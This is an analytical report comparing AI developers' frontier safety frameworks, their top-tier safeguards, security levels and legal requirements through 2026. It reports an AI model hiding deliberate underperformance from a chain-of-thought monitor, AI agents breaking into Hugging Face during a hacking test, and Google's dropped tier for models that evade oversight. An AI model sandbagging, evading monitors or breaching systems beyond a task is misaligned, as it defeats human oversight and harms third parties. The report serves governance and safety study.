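| AI R&D-4, 2025 | Outline | Outline | Outline | Outline |
| AI R&D-5, 2025 | Outline | Outline | Absent | Outline |
| New weapons, 2026: own plan | Outline | Outline | Outline | Outline |
| New weapons, 2026: recommendation | Outline | Complete | Outline | Outline |
| Automated research, 2026: own plan | Outline | Outline | Outline | Outline |
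| Automated research, 2026: recommendation | Outline | Complete | Outline | Outline |

No entry has a complete set of measures or a complete test, so all are blank in the sense used here. Between 2025 and 2026, though, Anthropic filled part of the gap left by CBRN-4, mostly by extending safeguards it already had.

### Goals with dates

The Frontier Safety Roadmap, which the policy has required since version 3.0, contains more concrete plans for safeguards. Anthropic calls these plans public goals rather than hard commitments. It promises to grade its progress openly and to try not to weaken a goal simply because it has failed to reach it. The Roadmap covers most of the subjects of the 2023 sketch, so it shows how far the company has come on each of them.

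Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of goals it has completed or changed, records a February promise to start one to three ambitious security projects by 1 April. The company started two. One was a small-scale trial of working under extreme security, including on isolated networks. In May it moved the deadline for the trial's first phase from mid-May to the end of September so that staff could concentrate on ordinary security improvements. By then it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, "when powerful AI may be developed".

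By October Anthropic had built prototype environments and run workloads in them to see how much productivity it would lose. It had not focused on comparable physical security, but planned to move some of the systems that run its models into isolated environments soon. The obstacles here seem to have been lost productivity and competing demands on staff more than ignorance of how to isolate a network. By Anthropic's account, the other project met its goal in full. It produced a way to check that an output came from a particular set of weights, so that Anthropic could notice if an attacker had replaced or altered a model.

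Automated detection has also advanced. Anthropic built an automated attacker to test its biological weapons filters, and gave it the same eight questions as the participants in its reward scheme, on three generations of filters. The attacker did at least as well as the best human attempt in all 24 combinations, and better in 23. It took one or two days, while the participants had taken weeks or months. By 1 January 2027, Anthropic aims to have central records of all critical AI development work, with AI searching them for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It has set the same date for a system that investigates cyberattacks on some of its products with little or no human help. These goals resemble the 2023 sketch's idea of watching all use, though the sketch also called for alarms that triggered a shutdown.

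Alignment has moved in the opposite direction. Until October 2026, the Roadmap contained a goal to check training data systematically against Claude's constitution, the document that describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave. The goal also covered assessing the models' behaviour with tools that examine their inner workings, and challenging the company's own safety arguments, probably by testing the assessments on deliberately misaligned models.

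Anthropic retired the goal on 19 October without replacing it, so the affirmative case, which the company thought generally impossible in 2023, now has no dated goal. Anthropic reported that it had kept the constitution up to date and that every recent system card included evidence from those tools. It had attacked its arguments less extensively than it intended, and it had stopped routinely running the check on training data because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. The assessments continue, and the company says it is considering which goals would be most effective.

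Even the remaining goals are on a tight schedule. In the Roadmap, Anthropic judges it plausible that its systems could automate or dramatically speed up top-level research "as soon as early 2027", and it expects to have achieved most of its goals by then. But the target date for its broad set of security improvements is 1 July 2027, and it aims to complete only a strong majority of them. Anthropic's list of what it expects to have in place still includes the consistent use of systematic alignment audits, which was part of the goal it has retired.

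### The threshold arrives

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced on 10 November 2026, in an amendment to its prospectus, that it had met the threshold for automated AI research. The company based the decision on the future models it expected and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had seen from current models. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, states that this model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. The policy allows this because Anthropic may count a doubling of progress that it expects as well as one that it observes.

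Version 3.4 has no equivalent of the 2023 rule that halted training until the next level's containment measures were ready. When Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, it had finished the two security projects and the automated attacker. Its monitoring goal was not due for several weeks, and it no longer had an alignment goal.

It is also unclear whether the announcement triggered the requirement for outside review, which applies to Risk Reports on models that Anthropic concludes have crossed the threshold. Anthropic had reached its decision without concluding that any existing model had crossed it. Anthropic's commitment to delay when it is in the lead would require clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model.

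Anthropic did slow down at the end of the month, when it held back the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco reported. It had made clear in version 3.1 of its policy that it could pause whenever it saw fit. The policy does not clearly require it to do so, or specify which safeguards must be in place before releases resume.

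## OpenAI's Critical level, from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI wrote no more about the safeguards for Critical, its top tier, than Anthropic did for CBRN-4, but since April 2025 its Preparedness Framework has required it to halt development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards. In September 2026 OpenAI declared a model Critical for the first time and released the model two days later.

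### The 2023 beta

OpenAI (2023) published the first version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023 as a beta. It rated models low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each model received two ratings, one without safeguards and one with them. OpenAI could release a model only if its rating with safeguards was medium or lower, and had to stop developing it if that rating was critical.

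To restart, OpenAI needed safeguards that lowered the rating, and it checked them by rerunning the capability tests on the safeguarded model. This check was weak because a model that has learned to refuse dangerous questions will do badly on the tests even if a determined user could still get it to answer. In 2025 OpenAI called the approach "flawed" and promised to assess each safeguard separately. This was an improvement at the High level, but at the Critical level OpenAI put nothing specific in place of the old check, so it no longer had a set result to reach before resuming work on a critical model.

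OpenAI also dropped persuasion from the framework in 2025. In the beta, a model was critical for persuasion if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI decided that the category did not fit its definition of severe harm and left the subject to its other policies. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz agreed that many of the dangers need a response from society as a whole, but did not think this excused OpenAI. Deleting a tier removes an unspecified safeguard without anyone learning whether it was possible. Harmful manipulation now has risk tiers in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that covers the company's legal duties.

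### What High and Critical mean

The second version, from April 2025, has only two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI dropped Low and Medium because they had played no part in its decisions. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI explained that High capabilities could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while Critical ones could open new routes. A High model needs security controls during development, but its other safeguards only have to be ready before deployment. A Critical model needs safeguards during development even if OpenAI never plans to release it, because a thief, an employee or the model itself could cause harm before any release.

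OpenAI defines the levels in three categories.

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic training in a relevant field meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, in making known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a new agent in the US government's most dangerous class; or, connected to equipment, makes a regulated or new biological threat from start to finish without human help |
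| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finds unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems and builds working attacks on them without human help; or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, by 2024 standards | Fully automates AI research, as shown by a superhuman research agent or by a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

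A "hardened" system has added defences against attack. OpenAI's example of Critical self-improvement is a gain as large as the one between its models o1 and o3, made in only four weeks. Anthropic's threshold for automated research requires AI progress to run twice as fast, and OpenAI's requires it to run five times as fast, so a company could cross Anthropic's threshold well before it reached Critical.

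### The halt and what surrounds it

The Critical row for biology requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard". The self-improvement row has the same wording, and the cybersecurity row adds only the word "standards". The biology row also commits OpenAI to contribute to better public policy and pandemic preparedness.

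OpenAI did not explain whether the halt covered one model or every model near the threshold. It could also specify safeguards without having built them, but elsewhere in the document it required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks of a Critical model during development, so it should write the standard and meet it before continuing development. It did not describe the standard, writing only that its approach would have to withstand malicious insiders and outsiders as well as misaligned models, and that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical.

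At High, by contrast, OpenAI refers to six pages of safeguards. It "will require" security practices such as multi-factor authentication, approval by several people for changes to critical infrastructure, staff on call at all hours and regular outside audits. Against misuse, it lists refusal training, monitoring and identity checks, and suggests ways to test them, such as measuring the effort attackers need for each success. To test oversight of a misaligned model, it suggests that staff deliberately train a hostile agent and see whether the monitors catch it. But OpenAI calls these lists of safeguards illustrative, says many of the techniques need more research, and does not set the results needed to pass the tests. For self-improvement, it requires only the security controls at High.

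| Tier | Trigger | Goal | Measures | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, 2025 | Outline | Outline | Complete for security, otherwise outline | Outline |
| Critical, 2025 | Outline | Outline | Absent | Outline |

The only outline of a test for Critical safeguards comes from OpenAI's general process, which calls for a Safeguards Report assessing how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains. High also has only outlines, except for its security measures. OpenAI sets no passing mark at either level, so its absence at Critical may reflect a general habit. The lack of specified measures at Critical is more informative, because OpenAI gives examples of measures for High.

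AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks AI companies' safety practices, said in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the new version was clearly better than the old one but "underspecified" and totally inadequate, especially on misalignment. Its main complaint was that OpenAI hardly ever stated how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked, and so had committed to little. That criticism was about the High safeguards, which OpenAI had described in the most detail. AI Lab Watch also thought the Critical threshold for cybersecurity sounded "extremely high". Less than 17 months after publishing the framework, OpenAI declared that a model had passed that threshold.

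### If a rival goes first

Some of Anthropic's promises to delay depend on its competitors' progress. OpenAI has a clause that lets it lower the safeguards it requires in an area if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system there without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, remain more protective than the other developer, and share information to prove that it is.

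The duty to announce a change constrains OpenAI at High, where outsiders could compare the change with the published safeguards. At Critical, OpenAI has published no safeguards to compare it with. The requirement to remain more protective than a rival is also easy to meet if the rival has no safeguards. It is unclear whether the clause could lift the halt, because the halt is not a level of safeguards.

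Rivals can also affect the decision less visibly. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders that advises on whether safeguards are sufficient, considers, among other things, the risk that other companies' models already pose. If those models are dangerous enough, the same safeguards could look more acceptable, and OpenAI applies none of the clause's conditions to this judgement.

### Astra reaches Critical

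On 6 August 2026 OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, which was still in development. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company was already dealing with an incident that did not involve Astra, in which AI agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

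OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), and released the model two days later. Much of the evidence is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that some of the flaws were in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, then exploited a different one from memory. OpenAI therefore built a second set from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended, and Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported.

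OpenAI's security experts then had Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. The experts could supervise for safety but not offer ideas or steer the work. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts later found that the copy it attacked lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra adapted its attack to the public version in another 12 hours. It also took at most 12 hours to find flaws in the operating system and use them to gain higher privileges.

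Irregular, an outside security company, had more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found serious flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. The definition of Critical depends on the word "hardened", and two sets of experts could evidently apply it differently to the same model, which is why the trigger counts only as an outline. OpenAI chose the more cautious reading.

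Astra was not Critical in the other categories. OpenAI rated it High in biology, where it scored below the provisional thresholds on all four tests for Critical. It came closest in predicting which variants of a virus shell would assemble properly, scoring 0.53 against a threshold of 0.60. OpenAI judged that it had not reached High in self-improvement.

### Whether OpenAI halted

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 7 August it also paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it kept its largest planned training run on hold while smaller-scale training and tests continued. It restarted the large run on 28 August, four days before it declared Astra Critical.

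If the row applied from 7 August, OpenAI should have halted work, because it had published no Critical standard and the instruction to halt has no exception for work under tighter security. OpenAI could reply that it did not formally rate Astra as Critical until 1 September, by which time it had worked out the safeguards and had nothing left to wait for. The wording allows this reading, but it would mean that a company never has to halt if it finishes writing its safeguards before making the rating official.

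OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but did not. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that a rewrite was under way while models were already approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds.

### How much of the row OpenAI has filled

OpenAI wrote in its September announcement that its safeguards had to "robustly prevent" malicious users from attacking hardened systems with Astra, and to detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. This is a fuller goal than the 2025 row contains.

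OpenAI also said it had encrypted saved copies of the model and isolated the computers that run it. It required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, in training, testing or ordinary use. If a monitor reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the work unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors. For the public release, OpenAI trained the model to refuse more reliably, limited advanced cyber work to vetted users and added a monitor that can stop a task.

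An auditor could check the monitoring rules, so that part of the cyber row is close to complete. The rest is still an outline. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals), compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four outside teams found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. These are good results, but OpenAI did not publish in advance what result would have delayed the release.

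Most of these measures extended methods OpenAI already had. Based on tests it ran afterwards, the company believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, so the problem there was the safeguards' coverage. OpenAI therefore seems to have had the techniques for much of the cyber row before it wrote them down.

Monitoring for misalignment is a more doubtful case. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide this, a monitor that read its reasoning caught less than 11% of cases, compared with nearly all cases for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch such behaviour reliably. In other tests, Astra could not carry out difficult hidden reasoning without detection, and it tried to break rules less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. But a monitor matters most when the model is trying to evade it,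 as Astra was instructed to do in the first test.

OpenAI wrote on 28 September that it was working on a framework to codify its documentation requirements for training. In November, *Managing frontier AI risk* outlined OpenAI's safeguards at each stage, from sandboxes in research to protections against misuse in public use. Neither is a new Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI's *Safety* page lists none among its announcements from 7 October to 9 November. OpenAI had apparently not published one by early December, so the table still contains the 2025 wording.

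The biology row is also still blank, though OpenAI has begun to prepare for it. It is developing four detailed scenarios, and its two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists helped expand the list of safeguards it is considering. OpenAI has not published a similar plan for the self-improvement row.

### A halt without conditions for lifting it

The halt had some value even without a written standard. The framework named a threshold, and OpenAI announced within a day that it might have reached that threshold. It then delayed parts of Astra's development and release, which it said greatly set back its research. It is hard to know how much the framework contributed to these decisions, because the Hugging Face incident would have been a reason to slow down anyway.

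The weakness is in how a halt ends, because the same executive can write the Critical standard and then judge that a model meets it. OpenAI's chief executive or a delegate decides which risks are acceptable and has the final say on changes to the framework. The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the company's leaders appoint its members and can decide without it. A board committee can review decisions, and the board itself can reverse them. During a halt, the model already exists and every week of delay is expensive, which makes it tempting to write a standard that the model already meets. OpenAI published its list of required safeguards for Astra in the same announcement as its verdict that Astra had them.

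The 2026 Hugging Face incident gives OpenAI a good argument for waiting to write a Critical standard. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and large training runs, which it considered the riskiest work, but the incident happened during an evaluation. A standard written in 2025 would probably have had the same gap.

This is a reason to expect revisions, but OpenAI could have published a minimum standard in 2025 and strengthened it after the incident. It would then have had to explain any weakening of that standard, and outsiders could have held the company to it during the August pause.

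The self-improvement row carries the greatest risk. One of its two indicators is a generation of model progress about every four weeks, sustained for several months. If that indicator triggered the halt after three months, OpenAI would have gone through about three generations of models before it had to begin writing the safeguards.

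## The top tiers at Google DeepMind, Meta and other developers, and what the law requires

Google DeepMind recommends a security level for every critical capability in its framework, using levels that RAND had already defined, whereas the ASL-4 and Critical standards were still unwritten in 2025. But Google DeepMind also left the most obvious gap of any developer. For models that could defeat automated monitoring, it wrote only "Future work" in place of safeguards, and it deleted the tier in April 2026.

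### Google's safeguards, 2024 to 2026

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) had one scale of safeguards for the security of the weights and another for deployment. The security scale ran from 0 to 4 and named techniques. At level 3, which Google thought roughly equal to RAND's fourth level, staff could open a model only from hardened, tamper-resistant workstations that kept detailed logs. At level 4, very few people could access the weights, and Google would train and run its most valuable models on dedicated hardware with "confidential compute", which protects data even while a chip is processing it.

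The deployment scale ran from 0 to 3. At level 2, Google would set a limit on the number of incidents in advance and release the model only after a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, had shown that the safeguards met that target. Level 3 called for high confidence that nobody could use the dangerous capability at all, and Google wrote that the technical options for this were "currently an open research problem". Few developers have admitted so directly that they lack a technique. The admission applied only to models available to outsiders, because level 3 also allowed tightly restricted and monitored use inside the company.

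Google's 2024 document listed measures by level, but Google had not yet decided which capabilities called for which levels. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) assigned levels to capabilities but dropped both of the 2024 scales. It expressed security in RAND's levels instead, adopting RAND's principles but not the concrete measures RAND had listed. That version and every later one set security goals for capabilities but include few firm measures. Google explains that AI security is an area of active research, so it expects the measures to change.

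Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from 17 April 2026 and was still the newest edition in late September, according to Rijo's *Google raises security to level 2+* (2026). The framework has five critical capability levels.

| Critical capability | Recommended security | Google's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Helps groups with low to medium resources to cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 2+ | Some of these weapons are hard to defend against, but the groups that gain most are unlikely to be able to steal the model |
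| Helps with high-impact cyberattacks enough to cause severe harm | 2+ | States might want the model, but better automated defence could limit the damage, so stronger security is probably not worth its cost to innovation |
| Systematically changes people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm (exploratory) | 2+ | The harm would come more slowly, and society could defend itself |
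| Has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | 3 | A thief could reach more powerful models sooner, though the weights are worth less without the systems around them |
| Can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | 4 | A thief with enough computing power could soon reach capabilities far beyond the others listed here |

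Google created level 2+ by extending RAND's second level to protect against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, for example through background checks and round-the-clock threat hunting. Until April 2026, Google recommended only level 2 for the three misuse capabilities. Anthropic moved in the opposite direction in 2025, when it removed sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop.

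In its reasoning about cyberattacks, Google says that protecting such a model from states would probably cost more than it was worth. It doesn't claim that it would be unable to do so.

Google recommends level 4 for automated research but doesn't commit to it. It writes that the whole field must adopt this level, but it allows itself to continue with less if it judges its security adequate on other grounds, such as matching what other companies apply to similar models. If every other company protected such models poorly, Google could do the same and still follow its framework.

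Google's framework now sets out a process for deployment safeguards. Google develops protections, which may include safety training, monitoring, identity checks and rewards for people who find weaknesses. It then tests them, assesses the remaining risk, and sends the safety case for a critical capability to internal reviewers. Google has dropped the limit on incidents it set in 2024 and has not replaced it with another threshold that the safeguards must meet. Version 2.0 named three internal councils that might review Google's plans. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* judged the latest version an improvement overall but found its new governance section thin. That section does not name any body that takes the decisions.

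Google has also gradually dropped its stop rule. In 2024 it wrote that if a model approached a critical level before its safeguards were ready, it would put development or deployment on hold, or take other steps such as more precise testing. In February 2025 it wrote only that its response "may involve" a hold, and since September 2025 the framework has not mentioned one. Google still requires approval before it releases a model with a critical capability, and it considers further development of such a model acceptable only if it judges the security adequate.

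Google does not seem to have reached either of its research tiers. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although parts of the work were becoming automated with people still involved. A month later Anthropic announced it had met its own threshold for automated research. The two companies define the threshold differently, and Google's definition has become vaguer. Version 2.0 of its framework gave progress at twice the 2020 to 2024 rate as an example of substantial acceleration, but Google has given no figure since version 3.0.

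### Models that defeat the monitor

Version 2.0 also introduced two levels of "instrumental reasoning" to address what Google called deceptive alignment, the risk that an AI system deliberately undermines human control. A model reaches level 1 when it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out that it could significantly undermine human control. Google's safeguard for this level was an automated monitor that reads the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. A model reaches level 2 when Google cannot rule out the same danger even with the monitor running.

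Google said that for a model below level 1, it could argue that the model was incapable of substantially undermining human control. At level 1, it would need to argue that the monitor would catch the model's attempts to do so, and would support this with a control evaluation, in which a red team tests whether the safeguards hold against a model trying to beat them. A model reaches level 2 when the monitor can no longer pass that test.

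The tier therefore begins where the only safeguard Google had named for this danger fails. This makes "Future work" better evidence of missing technique than the blanks at Anthropic and OpenAI. CBRN-4 and Critical describe what a model can do, and a company might have suitable safeguards without having written them down. Google's level 2 describes the failure of a safeguard, and Google would have had little reason not to name a replacement if it had one. It could still have kept such a model away from sensitive work, or not used it at all, but it lacked a way to rely on the model for important work.

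By September 2025 Google was less confident even about level 1. In February it had called monitoring "an effective mitigation", but in version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) it called monitoring "one possible mitigation". Google now described its whole approach to misalignment as illustrative and set no criteria for deciding whether the risk was acceptable. The entry for level 2 had not changed.

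Version 3.1 has no level 2. Google kept the description of level 1 almost word for word but made it a "tracked" capability level, a new category for harm that would be significant but not severe. Google's list of changes includes the merger of misalignment and AI research into one category, but not the removal of level 2. Like OpenAI with persuasion, Google dropped a tier with unspecified safeguards without showing that it could specify them.

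The change brought some benefit. Google's plan for level 1 had been only an illustration. Google now promises to periodically assess any model that reaches the level, including its use inside the company, and to add safeguards such as chain-of-thought monitoring if the risk is unacceptable. It also expects misalignment to become a severe danger only at the research levels, where it requires a safety case. But a model might learn to evade its monitor long before it could replace a team of researchers, and the framework no longer has a tier for such a model. OpenAI has already seen a limited version of this problem in its tests of Astra.

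These are the scores for Google's highest tiers.

| Entry | Trigger | Goal | Measures | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated research, 2024 | Outline | Outline | Outline | Outline |
| Models that defeat monitoring, 2025 | Outline | Outline | Absent | Absent |
| Automated research, 2026 | Outline | Complete for theft, otherwise outline | Outline | Outline |

The 2026 entry counts as complete for theft because RAND's fourth level already specifies an attacker and a degree of protection. Google introduces its examples of measures, such as isolating the weights and improving data-centre security, with the words "may include". The entry is fuller than OpenAI's Critical rows and about as full as Anthropic's recommendation for automated research, but it is still blank by the definition used here. Google's explanation is that it cannot always anticipate the right safeguards for models beyond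 the current frontier, so it may choose them when a model reaches the level.

### Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

Meta rewrote its framework on 8 April 2026, the date of its *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* starts from catastrophic outcomes in three areas: chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and loss of control. Meta works out the scenarios that could lead to each outcome and asks whether a model would "substantially contribute" to any of them. If so, it will develop or deploy the model only when safeguards are "defined, implemented, and validated".

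Meta usually decides whether the safeguards are enough by asking the same question again with them in place. It therefore judges them against the same threshold that triggered the need for them. This test is neater than anything in Google's framework, but it is just as hard for an outsider to apply, because Meta's staff must judge what counts as a substantial contribution. The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk makes the decision. Meta promises to publish a report with each release that gives enough evidence to justify its rating of the remaining risk and lists known problems with its tests.

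Meta describes the safeguards it "expects to need", so they are more a forecast than a commitment. Unusually, its framework also covers the case where a model reaches the critical threshold and Meta cannot make it safe. Meta releases the weights of some of its models, after which anyone can remove their safeguards. OpenAI's and Anthropic's products mostly don't raise this difficulty.

Microsoft expects to need limits on data transfer at its top tier. These limits are a technique and not just a goal, but Microsoft's expectation is not a commitment to use them. At the end of 2025, Amazon had no rule requiring it to stop development, so it could have kept training a model in its top tier whatever the state of the model's safeguards.

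xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in effect from 30 June, is harder to score because xAI does not describe a top tier. It refers to "risk tiers" for each kind of risk without saying which capabilities would put a model in which tier. Its safeguards against misuse, such as training the model to refuse, system prompts and filters, apply to its models in general. In xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), the previous version, the company had said that it would outline quantitative thresholds. Its 2026 account of how it decides whether a risk is acceptable contains no figures.

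xAI describes loss-of-control scenarios as "speculative and difficult to precisely specify". It trains its models against deception, tests them in sandboxes and measures tendencies that might make the danger worse, but it does not say what it would do if the measurements were bad. It does promise to continue developing a model only if the risks are acceptable, a commitment METR did not find in 2025. By the definition used here, xAI has no blank tier, because it has not outlined a trigger. Counting blank tiers would therefore make a company that described less look better.

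Chinese developers had published even less. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, compared eight companies' safeguards and listed a framework for each of the five American companies but none for the three Chinese ones, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, had promised at Seoul to publish a framework.

None of these companies has specified its top tier completely. The techniques that developers name for the highest levels are nearly always ways to protect the model's weights, such as Microsoft's limits on data transfer or the workstations and special hardware in Google's 2024 scale. For a highly capable model with aims of its own, developers mostly propose monitoring, and Google has deleted its tier for models that monitoring could not handle.

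### What the surveys and gradings count

Several studies compare frameworks, but their main results do not separate safeguards for current models from safeguards for tiers that no model has reached. METR's survey began in August 2024 as a list of the components that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had in common, and in March 2025 METR checked nine newer frameworks for the same components. The survey records whether a framework has a capability threshold or a halting condition, but it counts a threshold even if the framework specifies no safeguards for it.

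Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung proposed a rubric for grading frameworks in 2024 but did not grade any company with it. SaferAI graded twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, and two of its results are relevant to the top tiers. All twelve scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would tolerate, mostly because they relied on words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. A company that has not decided how much risk is too much cannot determine how effective its safeguards need to be. SaferAI also found that safeguards against loss of control were "vastly underdeveloped", and that companies typically described open research directions instead. Of all the studies' findings, this comes closest to a score for future tiers, because developers mostly associate loss of control with models more capable than today's.

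SaferAI's result also fits Google's framework, where security goals were more specific than plans for a model that evades oversight. SaferAI warned that outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible revision from a weakened commitment unless companies explain their changes. Google publishes a list of changes, but the list omitted the removal of a whole level.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies in six areas. Anthropic came first overall and in five of them. OpenAI led in the sixth, risk assessment, because it ran a wider range of tests and worked with more kinds of outside tester. Meta rose from sixth to fourth place after rewriting its framework in April, though the index covers much more than frameworks. xAI fell from fourth to seventh and received a failing grade, as did DeepSeek and last-placed Mistral.

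The reviewers credited Anthropic with a "comparatively established safety framework", and it led the index even though all its top entries were blank in July 2026. The ranking compares companies with one another, so the leader may still be far from having adequate safeguards for its next model.

### What the law requires a framework to contain

According to the National Law Review, California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, with some provisions to follow a year later. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) explains that the law creates no new liability for harm that AI systems cause and focuses on transparency and risk management. The law requires developers that build the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a framework.

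The framework must describe how the company "approaches" tasks that include setting thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, applying safeguards, using outside assessors, securing unreleased weights and managing the risks of internal use. Those risks explicitly include a model getting around oversight. The law allows thresholds to have several tiers but does not require it.

Under SB 53 a company must explain how it applies safeguards based on its assessments, which show what its current models can do. The company does not have to list the safeguards for a tier that none of those models has reached, so Anthropic's plan to decide on them later would probably satisfy the law's wording. The duty to follow a published framework also gives a company a reason to write less, since a detailed promise about a future model is easier to break than a vague one. The law does address one of SaferAI's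 complaints by requiring a company that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

Amendments brought New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, close to the Californian model. It also requires large developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks, but not to specify safeguards for future tiers. The federal government has not set a stricter standard. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an administration that has focused on winning the AI race against China and removing regulation it considers burdensome, while the states have continued to pass their own laws.

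The European Union asks for more. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and they can show that they comply by signing a voluntary Code of Practice, which Meta declined to sign in 2025. For each systemic risk, a signatory must define tiers by measurable capabilities, including at least one tier that its model has not reached, unless it can show that tiers do not suit the risk. Its framework must describe in broad terms the safeguards it would need at each tier, and estimate when its models will pass the highest tier reached so far.

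The Code therefore requires a signatory to describe safeguards for tiers it has not reached, but only in outline. Google's recommendation of level 4 security with a safety case would probably meet this requirement. The Code also requires safeguards to be "appropriate along the entire model lifecycle", as quoted in the Institute's 2025 comparison, but does not specify what is appropriate for a model that does not yet exist. METR's (2025) example framework, based mainly on the Code, includes placeholder sections for companies to fill in.

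OpenAI's Critical rows would be harder to defend under the Code, because they do not even outline any safeguards. But OpenAI covers its legal duties in its separate Frontier Governance Framework, so the gap in the Preparedness Framework is not in itself a breach. A signatory must also give its full framework to the EU's AI Office, while the public may see only a summary. A company could therefore have described its top-tier safeguards to the regulator and left them out of its public document.

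## Safeguards against state-backed attackers

At the top risk tiers, developers must guard against well-funded, often state-backed attackers who might steal a model's weights or pose as ordinary customers to get dangerous help from the model. The evidence that developers lack the necessary techniques is weaker for theft than for misuse. Security experts have published measures against theft up to the highest security level, and the main obstacles are expense, time and powers that only governments have. Filters against misuse have improved quickly, but developers have mostly tested them against a different kind of attacker.

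### RAND's five levels

Google DeepMind and Anthropic both describe security using terms from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including eight senior security staff at leading AI companies and six government specialists. They identified 38 ways to attack a company's weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins, and estimated how feasible each was for five grades of attacker. A company at a given security level should be able to stop the corresponding grade of attacker and all weaker ones.

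| Level | Attacker | Examples of measures added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multi-factor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through a restricted interface, approval by several people, attacks by an elite outside team, two independent layers of security |
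| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups in their standard operations, which the top nations can carry out more than 100 times a year | Hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, integrity tests for staff, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, suppliers restricted to the company itself or extremely reliable sources, eight independent layers |

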